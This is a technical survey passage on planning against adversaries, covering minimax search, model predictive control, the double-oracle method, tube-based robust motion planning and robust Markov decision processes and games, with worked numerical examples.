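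Real problems mix chance with opposition. The van's starter is fair and the gate is not, so a sensible plan is to turn the key until the engine starts and then take a road that the opponent can't close. Geffner and Geffner let the user mark each action as fair or adversarial. In their example, an agent on a grid of three rows and two columns wants to cross to the other column, where an opponent stands. The agent can jump a random number of rows up or down, while the opponent can move one row per turn or stay. In their solution, the agent keeps jumping until the opponent is two rows away and then crosses. However, an opponent who never leaves the middle row is never two rows away, so the solution relies on the opponent leaving that row, a fairness assumption that is easy to make by accident.

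Planning also takes more computation when actions can go wrong. The fastest planners for these problems first find a plan that assumes every action will turn out well, then add plans for the outcomes they missed. Geffner and Geffner compared PRP, the leading planner of this type, with their own, which reasons about all the branches together. On 51 problems in which an agent can dig for items at a nearby unsafe site or a safe one further away, PRP solved fewer than a fifth and their planner solved all. On 20 very large driving problems, PRP solved all and their planner solved none. The digging problems are hard for PRP because they contain very many short plans that work only with luck. Such plans are more common when an opponent picks the outcomes.

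### Looking a limited number of steps ahead

Minimax search is the standard way to find a policy against the worst replies. The program lists its possible actions, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to the end of the operation. Then it works backwards, taking the largest loss wherever the opponent chooses and the smallest wherever it chooses itself. Engineers solve the same recursion in H-infinity control, but the program explores only situations that can follow from the present one, so it doesn't have to tabulate the value of every state. If both sides move at the same time, the program has to solve a small table like the guard's at each point.

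With ten options per move, five moves by each side produce ten billion sequences. Alpha-beta pruning skips an action as soon as one reply makes it worse than an action already examined, which in the best case leaves about 200,000 sequences. The research programme RAID applied game search to combat, where the number of options is far larger. A complete search gives a guarantee against any opponent who sticks to the listed moves. Jensen and colleagues point out that in practice programs have to stop at some depth, and the search then becomes a rule of thumb for picking actions. The program has to estimate how good each situation at that depth is, and the guarantee depends on that estimate.

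Suppose that an interceptor has enough charge for three flights over six nights. On each of the first five nights the opponent sends a decoy, and the defender loses 1 if the interceptor ignores it. On the sixth night the opponent sends a real raid, and the defender loses 10 if the interceptor can't fly. A program that plans at most three nights at a time, counting the current one, places no value on leftover charge and intercepts decoys as early as it can will use all its charge on the first three nights. It then loses 1 on each of the next two nights and 10 on the last, a total of 12. A program that plans four nights at a time includes the raid in its plan on the third night, so it saves its last flight and loses only 3. A program with a shorter horizon, even one that plans only the current night, can also keep the loss to 3 if its estimate at the end of the horizon includes a loss of 10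 for an empty battery while the raid is still to come.

Receding-horizon planning, which engineers call model predictive control, repeats this kind of search at every step. The program plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first step, observes the new state and plans again. Replanning corrects many errors, but it can postpone a problem indefinitely, even without an opponent. For example, suppose the state evolves as x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), each step has a loss of x² + u², and the state at the end of the horizon adds no loss.

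| Steps the program looks ahead | Action | Next state | Total loss it predicts | Total loss if it repeats this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2x | x² | grows without limit |
| 2 | −x | x | 3x² | grows without limit |
| 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4x² | 4.33x² |

With a horizon of one step, acting adds to the predicted loss and brings no benefit, so the program does nothing and the state doubles at each step. With two steps, it holds the state where it is and incurs a loss of 2x² at every step. Three steps are enough to bring the state back towards zero, at a total loss close to the minimum of about 4.24x². *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) attributes this loss of stability to replacing an infinite horizon with a series of finite ones. The predicted losses in the table rise with the horizon, and *Optimal Control and Dissipativity of Linear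 Hermitian Matrix-Valued Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows that the same holds in a class of zero-sum games with no end value, so a short horizon can make an opponent look less dangerous than it is.

There is a simple condition on the end value that restores the guarantee. Write E(x) for the estimate that the program uses at the end of its horizon. The condition is that, for every state x,

E(x) ≥ min over u, max over v, of [ loss at this step + E(next state) ].

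In other words, a decision maker who arrives at x can always play one more step against the worst reply and do no worse than the estimate. Let W(x) be the loss that the program calculates at x by looking a fixed number of steps ahead. Having taken one step, the program has one step fewer left from its old plan, and by the condition, adding a step at the far end does not raise the total. So whatever the opponent does,

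W(x(t)) ≥ loss at step t + W(x(t+1)).

Adding up these inequalities shows that the total loss is at most W(x(0)), provided losses are never negative. In the example, E(x) = 5x² satisfies the condition, because the loss over one step plus the estimate at the next state is at most 4.33x². Planning one step ahead with this estimate guarantees a total loss of at most 4.33x², and the actual loss is 4.25x². The estimate 3x² fails the condition, since the same sum is 4x². Planning with it still works here, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that. *On receding-horizon approximation in time-varying optimal control* (2023) uses a condition of this form to bound how far a planner with a one-step horizon falls short of the best policy.

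Finding a suitable E is the difficult part. Engineers usually require the plan to end in a safe set of states and add a cost that is valid inside it. Requiring a safe set shrinks the region from which the controller works, as *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) explains, and a larger region typically needs a long horizon. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, avoid the safe set by adding a short tail to the plan and giving its cost a large weight. They prove that, if the weight is large enough, the guaranteed region includes every state from which the controller can get close to the target within its horizon, and that the program always has a solution there. Without such a guarantee, a planner could drive the van into a dead-end street because the wall is one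 step beyond its horizon.

Planning with approximate end values still loses some performance. Kunisch and Pfeiffer (2018), in *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control*, show for a class of control problems without an opponent that using the exact value function as the end value gives the optimal control, and that the error from an approximate one shrinks exponentially as the horizon grows. Chang and Marcus (2001), in *Markov Games*, derive error bounds for a player who plans by receding horizon against an opponent who uses the worst-case policy. The errors can be large in long games. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* studies programs that repeatedly approximate the value function in games where each step counts for a fraction δ of the one before. An approximation error of ε can lead to a loss of up to 2δε/(1 − δ)², or 180ε when δ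 = 0.9.

### The double-oracle method

Search considers both sides' moves together. Another approach uses an ordinary planner, which does not model opponents, inside a game solver. McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed this approach for a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent watches with hidden sensors. The robot knows the map and what a sensor can see from each position, but not where the sensors are.

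If the robot knew the positions, it would have an ordinary route-finding problem in which visible places cost more. Since it doesn't, the problem is a zero-sum game, with routes as the robot's choices and sensor placements as the opponent's. The full table of losses would be far too large to write out, because there are so many routes. McMahan and colleagues therefore build up a small part of it:

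1. Start with any route and any sensor placement.
2. Solve the game in which each side may use only the choices collected so far. This gives a probability for each route and each placement.
3. Hold the opponent's probabilities fixed and have an ordinary planner find the best route among all routes. Add it to the collection.
4. Hold the robot's probabilities fixed, find the most damaging placement among all placements, and add it as well.
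5. Repeat from step 2 until neither side finds an improvement.

The routines in steps 3 and 4 are called oracles, hence the name. The steps also give bounds on the true value of the game. The planner's new route has the smallest loss that any policy of the robot can achieve against the opponent's current probabilities, so that loss is a lower bound. The loss from the most damaging placement is an upper bound, because the robot can hold its loss to that amount by keeping its current probabilities. When neither side can improve, the two bounds are equal and the solution of the small game solves the whole game. This must happen eventually, because there are finitely many routes without loops and finitely many placements.

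A robot can take one of three routes, which cost 1, 2 and 3. There is one sensor, which adds 4 to the cost if it is on the route the robot takes. To save space, we start with the first two routes and the first two sensor positions.

| Routes in the small game | Sensors in the small game | Value | Robot's best route overall | Opponent's best sensor overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3.5 | route 3, loss 3 | no improvement, 3.5 |
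| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 3 | no improvement, 3 | sensor 3, loss 7 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 10/3 | no improvement | no improvement |

In the first small game, the robot takes each route half the time, and the opponent watches route 1 with probability 5/8. The opponent does not watch route 3, so the planner proposes it. The robot then takes route 3 every time, which lowers the average loss to 3. The opponent's best reply is to watch route 3, which raises the loss to 7. With that sensor position added to the game, the robot takes each route with probability 1/3. Its average loss is 2 for the routes plus 4/3 for the sensor, or 10/3, wherever the opponent puts the sensor. The opponent watches route 1 with probability 7/12, route 2 with probability 1/3 and route 3 with probability 1/12. A robot that always took the same route could not guarantee a loss below 5.

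Stopping early is harmless after some rounds and dangerous after others. After the first round, the robot's even mixture guarantees 3.5, which is close to the final value. After the second, the small game has a lower value, but its policy can lose 7. The upper bound from step 4 shows this, so a program that has to stop early should keep the policy with the best upper bound so far. The bound can be wrong, however, if the program that looks for the opponent's best sensor misses it. If that program overlooks position 3, the method stops, reports a value of 3 and sends the robot down route 3 every time.

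McMahan and colleagues tested the double-oracle method on a map of a university hall where robots played laser tag, with tables and boxes as obstacles. They divided the map into a grid and planned routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method. On a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, solving the whole game directly took 8,713 seconds, while the double-oracle method took 18.3 seconds over 30 rounds. Part of this gap arose because the direct method ran short of memory, but the double-oracle method was also faster on the smallest problem, taking 1.9 seconds against 56.8. It saves time because most routes through a building are never worth taking, and it doesn't have to list them.

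The method often works just as well on much larger games. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) reports that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough, and that researchers have used versions with learned, approximate best responses for the board game Barrage Stratego and the computer game StarCraft. The paper also proves that the method is not always fast. In one of its example games, both players pick a number, and the larger number wins 1, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to pick the largest number allowed, but the best response to any number is the next one up, so the method moves up one number per round. If each player picks a number by choosing twenty binary digits, one per move, the method can take about a million rounds. For games in the form of a tree, later variants guarantee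 that the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

The other limitation is that the robot and the opponent both commit at the start. The robot learns nothing on the way, so it can't check whether route 1 has a sensor before taking it. A robot that could see the sensor before setting out would lose at most 2 instead of 10/3. McMahan and colleagues chose this simplification because problems in which the robot can react to what it observes are much harder to solve. They call planning for future observations the most important missing element.

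### Carrying out the steps

A route planned on a grid must still be turned into movement. McMahan and colleagues used separate navigation software to steer the robot along the route. Larger systems have more layers. The battle planner CADET, for example, expanded a broad order into detailed tasks. In each case the upper layer uses an abstraction, a simplified model in which one symbol stands for many real situations. For example, "the robot is in room 2" covers every position in the room, and "go to room 3" covers a few seconds of steering.

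Fu, Tanner and colleagues (2012), in *Symbolic Planning and Control Using Game Theory and Grammatical Inference*, give a rule for when such a step may appear in the abstract model. The low-level controller must have a setting that works from every position the starting symbol covers, and every position where the controller can finish must belong to the next symbol. They prove that the real robot can then match any sequence of steps in the abstract model, so a planner can work entirely with symbols and pass the resulting plan to the controller.

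In one test, a robot has to visit all four rooms of a small apartment with six doors. Two doors are closed at any time. After each move by the robot, the opponent may open one of them and close another, subject to rules about which pairs it can close. The planner starts with the set of states in which the robot has visited every room and works backwards. It adds a state to the set if the robot is next to move and at least one move leads into the set, or if the opponent is next to move and every move does. When no more states can be added, the set contains every state from which the robot can force a win. The robot can force a win from 6 of the 24 starting positions under one version of the opponent's rules, but from none under two looser versions.

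The robot doesn't know the rules at first. It begins by assuming the doors never change, and adds each change it sees to its model of the opponent. In 300 games from random starting positions, a robot that never updated this model won none, the learning robot won 79, and a robot that knew the rules from the start won 82. The learning robot had learned all the rules after about 42 games.

Fu and colleagues prove that the robot will eventually win every winnable game if the opponent's rules belong to a family that can be learned from examples and the robot sees a sufficient sample of them. Before it has seen such a sample, it has no guarantee of winning. A model that leaves out some of the opponent's moves makes the winning region look too large, and a robot that plans with it may leave the true region, after which a capable opponent can always stop it from winning. Assuming instead that the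 opponent can close any pair of doors would be safe but useless, because the robot would calculate that it can't win and stop playing.

Fu and colleagues reply that an opponent who hides its moves to prevent learning weakens its own play. That is true when every game matters equally, but an opponent who can accept losing some minor encounters may prefer to save an unexpected move for an important one. Outside the laboratory, the decision maker also may not get 42 attempts.

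### Error tubes

A controller never follows a planned path exactly. Suppose that at each step it halves the robot's distance from the path, while bumps and wind push the robot by up to 0.1 metres. The error then stays within 0.2 metres, because half of 0.2 plus 0.1 is 0.2 again. Engineers call the region within this distance of the path a tube. If the planner keeps the path at least 0.2 metres from every obstacle, the robot won't hit anything. A wide tube rules out good paths through narrow gaps, but narrowing it requires faster and stronger corrections.

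Most methods fix the width of the tube in advance. Outland and Arya (2026), in *Robust Game-theoretic Motion Planning over Extended Time Horizons*, let the planner choose it along with the trajectory, in a game between two spacecraft. The width Φ changes over time as

dΦ/dt = −αΦ + Δ + D + η,

where Δ bounds the error of the model at the planned state, D bounds the outside disturbance, η is a small margin, and α measures how quickly the controller corrects. The error in the trajectory is at most Φ/α. If everything stays constant, Φ settles at (Δ + D + η)/α, so doubling α cuts the error bound to a quarter. Since Δ depends on the planned state, the planner can also choose a trajectory through states where its model is more accurate.

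The planner then has to satisfy each constraint with room to spare. Write a constraint as C ≤ 0, and let e stand for the error bounds of both craft. Outland and Arya prove that the real trajectories satisfy the constraint under every allowed disturbance if the planned ones satisfy

C + |∇C|·e + (H/2)‖e‖² ≤ 0,

where H bounds how sharply C curves. For a craft that must stay within a distance of 1, the constraint is x² − 1 ≤ 0. With an error of up to 0.1, the condition becomes x² − 1 + 0.2|x| + 0.01 ≤ 0, which means that the planned distance can be at most 0.9, as one would expect.

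Their algorithm, WOLF, searches for an equilibrium between the two craft under these stricter constraints and replans as the game goes on. They simulated two conflicts in orbit. In one, a satellite tries to jam commands from a ground station to another satellite while keeping the probability of being detected within a limit. The target turns its antenna and moves away, and the jammer finally backs off because of the limit. Over 50 random draws of disturbances of up to 3% of the applied control, an earlier solver without a tube broke the constraints in 26% of cases, the same solver with replanning in 20%, and WOLF in none. In the other conflict, a satellite with a large disc tries to keep another in the shade. The target escapes after about four minutes, the blocker catches it again at about seventeen, and eventually the target's battery runs so low that it shuts down most of its functions.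 WOLF needed a median of 1.63 seconds per planning step on a laptop processor, with a look-ahead of 30 seconds.

The comparison between 20% and 0% is the most informative result because it shows that replanning alone was not a substitute for the tube. Fifty runs without a violation could still happen fairly easily if the true rate were 3% or 4%, so the evidence for the guarantee comes mainly from the proof. The errors never used more than about half of the tube. This may partly reflect that random disturbances are milder than the worst case, but it also suggests that the planner was more restricted than necessary.

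The tube protects against errors in following the planned trajectories, but not against an opponent who chooses a different trajectory. WOLF finds local equilibria, where neither side gains from a small change of trajectory, and Outland and Arya note that a game may have many of them. If the target's operator follows a different equilibrium from the one the jammer planned for, the jammer's predictions are wrong by much more than the width of a tube. Replanning limits the damage, but the proof no longer covers the steps already taken.

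### What has to hold between the layers

A guarantee in the upper layer holds in the real world only if the lower layer can carry out every step the upper layer may choose, from every situation the step's starting symbol covers and under every allowed disturbance. The upper layer must also include everything the opponent can do, and the losses it assigns must be at least as large as the real ones. A safe abstraction therefore errs toward understating the decision maker's abilities and overstating the opponent's.

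The winning strategy in the apartment game relies on the opponent changing the doors only between the robot's moves. If the opponent could shut a door while the robot was heading for it, the robot would still be in the old room when the abstract model placed it in the new one, and the strategy would no longer apply. The model would need to allow for the robot failing to get through on any move. If the opponent could block every move this way, the robot might have no winning strategy.

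The three-route example shows how a small tracking error in the lower layer can break a guarantee in the upper one. Suppose that routes 1 and 2 run side by side, and that the robot drifts enough on either for a sensor on one to detect it on the other. The planner doesn't account for this, so it takes each route with probability 1/3 and calculates an average loss of at most 10/3. An opponent who puts the sensor on route 1 detects the robot two times out of three, and the average loss is 14/3, or about 4.7. The guarantee fails because the table of losses assumed that the robot follows its route exactly. The game solver worked correctly, and the robot drifted no more than its engineers expected.

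The remedy is to count a route as visible if the sensor can see any part of the tube around it. In the corrected table, a sensor on route 1 or route 2 adds 4 to the loss on both. Route 2 is then always worse than route 1, and the best policy is to take routes 1 and 3 with equal probability, for an average loss of 4 wherever the sensor is. A controller precise enough to keep the robot out of the neighbouring sensor's view would bring the average loss back to 10/3. Better steering can therefore reduce the average loss by up to 2/3 per trip in this game, a figure that neither the route planner nor the steering engineer could have worked out alone.

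## Robust Markov decision processes as a common model

The planners in the previous section either assume they know what an action will do or prepare for every outcome the opponent could force. In many problems, outcomes have probabilities that nobody knows exactly. The standard model for this case is the robust Markov decision process, and planners, control engineers and game theorists can all use its central equation.

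### The Bellman equation and its robust version

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and losses. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and c(s, a, s′) is the loss from that step. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system reached that state. The decision maker wants to minimise the expected total loss, with each step's loss given a fraction δ of the weight of the one before.

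Let V(s) be the smallest expected loss from state s onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

V(s) = min over a, of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ c(s, a, s′) + δV(s′) ].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) proves that this equation has exactly one solution when δ is below 1. Some policy that picks one fixed action in each state then does as well as any policy that randomises or remembers the past. A program can find V by starting with any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation, which multiplies the largest error by at most δ each time. With δ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below 1% of its starting size.

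For example, a courier has to get from a depot to a guard post. Each attempt at the bridge takes an hour and succeeds with probability 0.8, and failure returns the courier to the depot. The ferry takes an hour and a half and always works. If losses are measured in hours and not discounted, the expected loss V from the depot satisfies V = min{1 + 0.2V, 1.5}. Trying the bridge until it works takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 hours on average, so the courier should use the bridge.

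Now suppose the courier knows only that the bridge works with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. In a robust Markov decision process, an uncertainty set of possible transition probabilities replaces the single table, and the decision maker minimises the largest expected loss over the set. The robust Bellman equation is

V(s) = min over π(s), max over P(s) in U(s), of the sum over a and s′ of π(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a) × [ c(s, a, s′) + δV(s′) ],

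where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a, and U(s) contains the allowed transition probabilities out of s. For the courier, the equation becomes V = min{1 + 0.5V, 1.5}. The bridge could take two hours on average, so the courier should take the ferry.

If U(s) contains a single table, the maximum disappears and the equation describes ordinary planning under chance. If the decision maker's policy is fixed instead, the minimum disappears, leaving a planning problem for an imaginary adversary who chooses transition probabilities. Keeping both the minimum and the maximum gives robust control, because V(s) bounds the expected loss under every table in the set. The recursion behind H-infinity control has the same form, except that the adversary chooses pushes instead of probabilities.

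The equation also describes a two-player zero-sum game. Grand-Clément proves that, for suitable sets, it makes no difference whether the decision maker or the adversary commits first, so the best policy and the worst table form a saddle point. Lloyd Shapley introduced such games, called stochastic games, in 1953. Satia and Lave noticed the resemblance in 1973 in the first paper on robust Markov decision processes, although most work on the subject dates from after 2000. Because of this connection, results about stochastic games often answer questions about robust planning that planners had not yet studied.

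### What the adversary sees before it moves

The equation works state by state, so it suits an adversary whose choice of transition probabilities in one state doesn't restrict its choices in another. The set of transition probabilities available to this adversary is called s-rectangular because it contains every combination of the choices allowed in each state, just as a rectangle contains every combination of a width from one range and a height from another. An sa-rectangular set also lets the adversary choose separately for each action within a state.

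The example of the guard with two sites shows how s-rectangular and sa-rectangular uncertainty sets differ. Let q be the probability of an attack on A, and treat the attacked site as the next state. The expected loss is then 4(1 − q) if the guard is at A and 10q if the guard is at B. If the set is s-rectangular, the same q applies wherever the guard stands. The defender does best by guarding A with probability 5/7, for an expected loss of 20/7, as in the original game. If the set is sa-rectangular, the adversary may pick a different q for each position of the guard. The worst values are q = 0 for a guard at A and q = 1 for a guard at B, which give losses of 4 and 10, so the defender should always guard A. This adversary behaves like an attacker who sees where the guard is before striking.

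Grand-Clément makes the correspondence exact by showing that an sa-rectangular problem is a turn-based game. The decision maker chooses an action a in state s, which leads to an intermediate state (s, a), and the adversary then chooses the probabilities of the next state. Each half-step has a discount of √δ, so a full round has a discount of δ. Since the adversary moves second, the decision maker gains nothing by randomising. A program only has to compute the worst case of each action and choose the action whose worst case is smallest.

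An s-rectangular problem with a convex set, meaning one that contains every average of its members, is a simultaneous-move game. The program has to solve a small zero-sum game in every state, and the best policy may randomise. In each state, it needs to mix at most one more action than the dimension of the set there. The guard's uncertainty is a single number, q, so two actions are enough. The best probabilities can be irrational even in simple problems, though programs only approximate them anyway. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, two actions and whole-number rewards, and its best probability is √3 − 1.

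The one remaining difference between the game and the planning problem is that a player in a stochastic game may react to everything that has happened, whereas the adversary in the basic robust problem chooses its table once, before the start. With discounted losses this does not matter, because for these sets the adversary has a best strategy that depends only on the current state, or on the current state and action in the turn-based game. If the goal is to minimize the average loss over an unlimited future, players in simultaneous-move games may need the whole history, and results about games no longer carry over directly.

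### From an opponent's policy to transition probabilities

So far the adversary has been imaginary. To put a real opponent into the model, write T(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability of reaching s′ when the decision maker plays a and the opponent plays b. If the opponent picks b with probability σ(b | s), the decision maker faces the transition probabilities

P(s′ | s, a) = sum over b of σ(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b).

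Suppose the opponent sometimes puts a checkpoint on the courier's bridge. The courier crosses with probability 0.9 if there is no checkpoint and 0.4 if there is one, so if the opponent sets one up with probability σ, the courier crosses with probability 0.9 − 0.5σ. If σ is known to be 0.2, this gives the courier's original figure of 0.8. If σ is known only to lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the crossing probability can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, so doubt about the opponent becomes an uncertainty set for that probability. The set is s-rectangular if the opponent chooses b separately in each state without seeing a, and sa-rectangular if it sees a first.

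Researchers more often build the set from data, taking every table within some distance of an estimate. They commonly use total variation distance, where a radius of ρ lets the adversary move up to a fraction ρ of the probability from some outcomes to others. If the true table lies in the set with probability 95%, the policy's worst-case bound on loss holds with at least that probability. This guarantee assumes that the opponent still behaves as it did when the decision maker collected the data. The distance also does not account for what the opponent can do. A radius of 0.5 around the estimate of 0.8 lets the courier's chance of crossing fall to 0.3, although even a permanent checkpoint only lowers it to 0.4.

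The worst-case loss also depends on whether the decision maker averages over the other player's actions before or after the adversary changes the probabilities. The following example, restated in losses, comes from Wang (2026), *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Another player chooses evenly between two actions, one of which leads to a state with loss 1 and the other to a state with loss 0. The adversary may move half the probability. After the first action the loss stays at 1, and after the second the adversary can raise it to 1/2, so the average is 3/4. If the decision maker averages first, each state has probability 1/2, and the adversary can move all of the good state's probability to the bad one, for a loss of 1. The 3/4 figure is right if the decision maker is uncertain only about what happens after each known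 pair of actions. It is too optimistic if the decision maker is also uncertain about how often the other player chooses each action.

### Attacking the same site twice

An opponent will attack one of two sites tonight and the same site again tomorrow night. The defender can guard one site each night, loses 1 whenever the attack hits the unguarded site, and sees where each attack lands. A defender who guards a random site tonight and the attacked site tomorrow loses 1/2 on average tonight and nothing tomorrow, for an expected total of 1/2. No policy can guarantee a lower expected loss, because if the opponent picks its target by tossing a coin, the defender's first guess is wrong half the time.

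This becomes a robust Markov decision process if each night is a separate state. The uncertainty set contains two tables, "A on both nights" and "B on both nights". It isn't rectangular, because the choice for the first night determines the choice for the second. The smallest rectangular set that contains it also includes "A, then B" and "B, then A". The robust Bellman equation gives a loss of 1/2 for the second night alone and adds 1/2 for the first, for a total of 1. In this larger set, the first attack gives the defender no information about the second.

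| Defender's policy | Opponent keeps its target | Opponent may change its target |
|---|---|---|
| Guard a random site on both nights | 1 | 1 |
| Guard a random site, then the site attacked | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The last column gives worst-case losses. An opponent who expects the defender to guard the site it has already attacked will strike the other one, and the defender then takes the full loss of 1 on the second night.

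The gap grows with the number of nights. Over 100 nights, the defender can guarantee a loss of 1/2 against a fixed target, but only 50 against one that may change every night. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the adversary can choose new transition probabilities at each step after seeing the state, some policy that ignores the past is optimal.

Averaging the tables also removes the value of learning. Suppose the defender represents its doubt by one table that gives each site a probability of 1/2 every night. That table describes an opponent who tosses a new coin each night, against whom every policy has an expected loss of 1 over two nights. If the opponent instead tosses a coin once and keeps to the result, the defender can learn the target on the first night and reduce the expected loss to 1/2. The average is enough when an opponent redraws its choices independently at each step,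 as in the formula for P above, but it misdescribes an opponent with a settled but unknown goal.

Here the defender can repair the model by adding the first night's target to the state, so that the second night has two states, "A was attacked" and "B was attacked". The next attack is certain from each of these, so only the first night's attack is uncertain. The uncertainty set is now rectangular, and the robust Bellman equation gives the correct 1/2.

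The same method handles an opponent who can change its target only once per campaign. The state records the last site attacked and whether the change has happened. After the change, the defender knows the target and loses nothing more. Let W be the loss the defender can guarantee from tomorrow onwards if the opponent still hasn't changed. If the defender guards the last site with probability m, it loses 1 − m tonight and W later when the opponent stays, and m tonight and nothing later when the opponent moves. Making these totals equal gives m = (1 + W)/2, which is also the guaranteed loss. This loss is 1/2 with one night left, 3/4 with two and 7/8 with three, and it never reaches 1. Including the first night, the total stays below 1.5 however long the campaign lasts. The defender needs to know that the opponent can change only once.

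Enlarging the state works here because a single attack reveals which target the opponent wants. If an opponent who wants A attacks it only seven nights in ten, no single attack reveals the goal. The same hidden goal governs the probabilities in every state, so recording more past attacks doesn't make the uncertainty set rectangular. The defender then has to work with beliefs about the opponent's goal, which the next section covers.

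The right model depends on whether the opponent can revise its plans between encounters. A fixed goal suits a missile with its target already set, malware that can't receive new instructions, or a group that has trained for one building. A rectangular set suits an opponent who replans after every encounter, or a series of unrelated opponents. It is also no more conservative than a fixed-goal set when the defender will meet each situation only once and gets no earlier sign of the opponent's goal. When in doubt, the rectangular set is safer because it contains the fixed-goal set, so its guarantee holds for both. But if the opponent's goal is in fact fixed, the resulting policy loses 50 over 100 nights when it could have lost 1/2.

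A program that replans can make its uncertainty set rectangular by accident. Suppose the defender's program plans for an opponent with a fixed, unknown target, then solves the problem afresh on the second night with both targets still possible. It discards the first night's observations and loses another 1/2. Replanning preserves the defender's advantage from the opponent's fixed goal only if the program first removes the tables that past attacks have ruled out.

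### What a fixed goal costs to compute

Grand-Clément proves that, for a convex set, the robust Bellman equation gives the correct guarantee for every choice of losses, starting point and discount only if the set is s-rectangular. Reformulating the equation can't remove this requirement. The equation assumes that the adversary can choose the worst action in every state at once. For example, the worst continuation after an attack on A is an attack on B, and after an attack on B it is an attack on A. An opponent with a fixed target can't switch targets in this way.

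Without rectangularity, even checking a policy can be very hard. Suppose a traveller moves at random between towns joined by one-way roads, and the decision maker gains 1 at each visit to the home town. The adversary sets the probabilities along the roads, but the probabilities leading into each town must also add up to 1. It wants the traveller to come home as rarely as possible, and the best it could achieve is a tour that visits every town once before returning. Working out the decision maker's worst case therefore shows whether such a tour exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known. The difficulty comes from the rule about incoming probabilities, which ties the adversary's choice in one town to its choices in all the others.

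Even when the set contains only two tables, finding the policy with the best guarantee is NP-hard in general, so a defender who has narrowed the opponent down to two fixed plans may still be unable to compute the best response. Knowing that the two are equally likely doesn't help, because minimising the average loss over two tables is also NP-hard. The difficulty arises in problems with many states, where the defender learns a little from each observation about which table is true and the best action depends on the whole record. The two-site problem doesn't have this difficulty because its record contains a single fact.

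Uncertainty about losses is easier to handle than uncertainty about transitions. If the decision maker knows the transition probabilities and has a finite list of possible loss functions, linear programming finds the best guarantee without assuming rectangularity. But Grand-Clément shows that checking a policy is NP-hard in general when uncertain losses and uncertain transitions depend on each other, even if the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular. A real opponent can easily create this dependence, for instance if the site it prefers to attack is also the one where it would do the most damage.

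### Several players, each with its own doubts

In a robust Markov game, several players act in the same process, and each has its own uncertainty set. The opponents are now players with their own losses, and the uncertainty sets cover what remains uncertain, such as how the world responds to a combination of actions. Each player judges a combination of policies, one per player, by its worst-case loss over its own uncertainty set. The combination is a robust Nash equilibrium if no player can lower its worst-case loss by changing only its own policy. Wang credits Kardeş and colleagues with proving that such equilibria exist in games with discounted losses.

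Linear programming quickly solves an ordinary two-player zero-sum game like the guard's, but computing a robust Nash equilibrium is hard once the rewards are uncertain. Wang reports that Jeremy McMahan and colleagues (a different group from the inventors of the double-oracle method) proved that this problem is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games. That means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary general-sum game, for which nobody knows a fast method.

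The guard's game suggests why. Suppose that an unguarded A is worth between 8 and 12 to both sides, and an unguarded B is worth 4. Whatever the true value of A, one side's loss is the other's gain. But the defender plans for A being worth 12 and the attacker plans for it being worth 8, so together they are playing a general-sum game. At the robust equilibrium, the defender guards A with probability 2/3, which makes the attacker indifferent between the targets when A is worth 8, and the attacker strikes A with probability 1/4. The defender's worst-case expected loss is 3.

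That figure isn't a guarantee, because the defender could lose 12 × 1/3 = 4 if the attack comes at A. Guarding A with probability 3/4 instead limits the loss to 3 wherever the attack comes and whatever A is worth. A defender who wants protection and doesn't need to predict the attacker can therefore skip the robust equilibrium and treat the attacker and the uncertain value as a single adversary, which makes the game zero-sum again.

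Because of the hardness result, most of the recent algorithms look for a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player its part, and no player would do better by deciding beforehand to ignore the advice. Programs can compute such equilibria by letting simulated players learn from repeated play and recording how often each combination occurs. But enemies don't normally share a mediator, so this equilibrium is less useful than a saddle point for deciding how to act against an opponent.

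### How much data the players need

Much of the research since 2025 concerns how many observations an algorithm needs to find an approximate equilibrium. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players, so six players with ten actions each have a million combinations. Shi and colleagues' method estimates the outcomes of every combination, so its data requirement grows with that number. The data requirement of Wang's algorithm depends only on the largest number of actions any one player has, apart from logarithmic factors.

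The algorithm works backwards from the last stage. At each state, simulated players repeatedly choose actions, and the algorithm draws a batch of outcomes for each combination they choose. Each player estimates its own worst case from the batch and shifts towards actions that have done well. A single outcome isn't enough, because a worst case is not a simple average and can't be estimated from one outcome without bias. With a batch of n outcomes, the average error is at most the spread between the best and worst future values divided by 2√n, however many states there are.

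The bounds show when this is worthwhile. The figures below ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and assume 100 states, ten stages, ten actions per player, a reward of up to 1 per stage, an adversary who can move half the probability, and a tolerated error of up to 1 in the total reward.

| Players | Outcomes needed to estimate every combination | Outcomes needed by Wang's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
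| 2 | 20 million | 1.6 billion |
| 4 | 2 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 200 billion | 1.6 billion |

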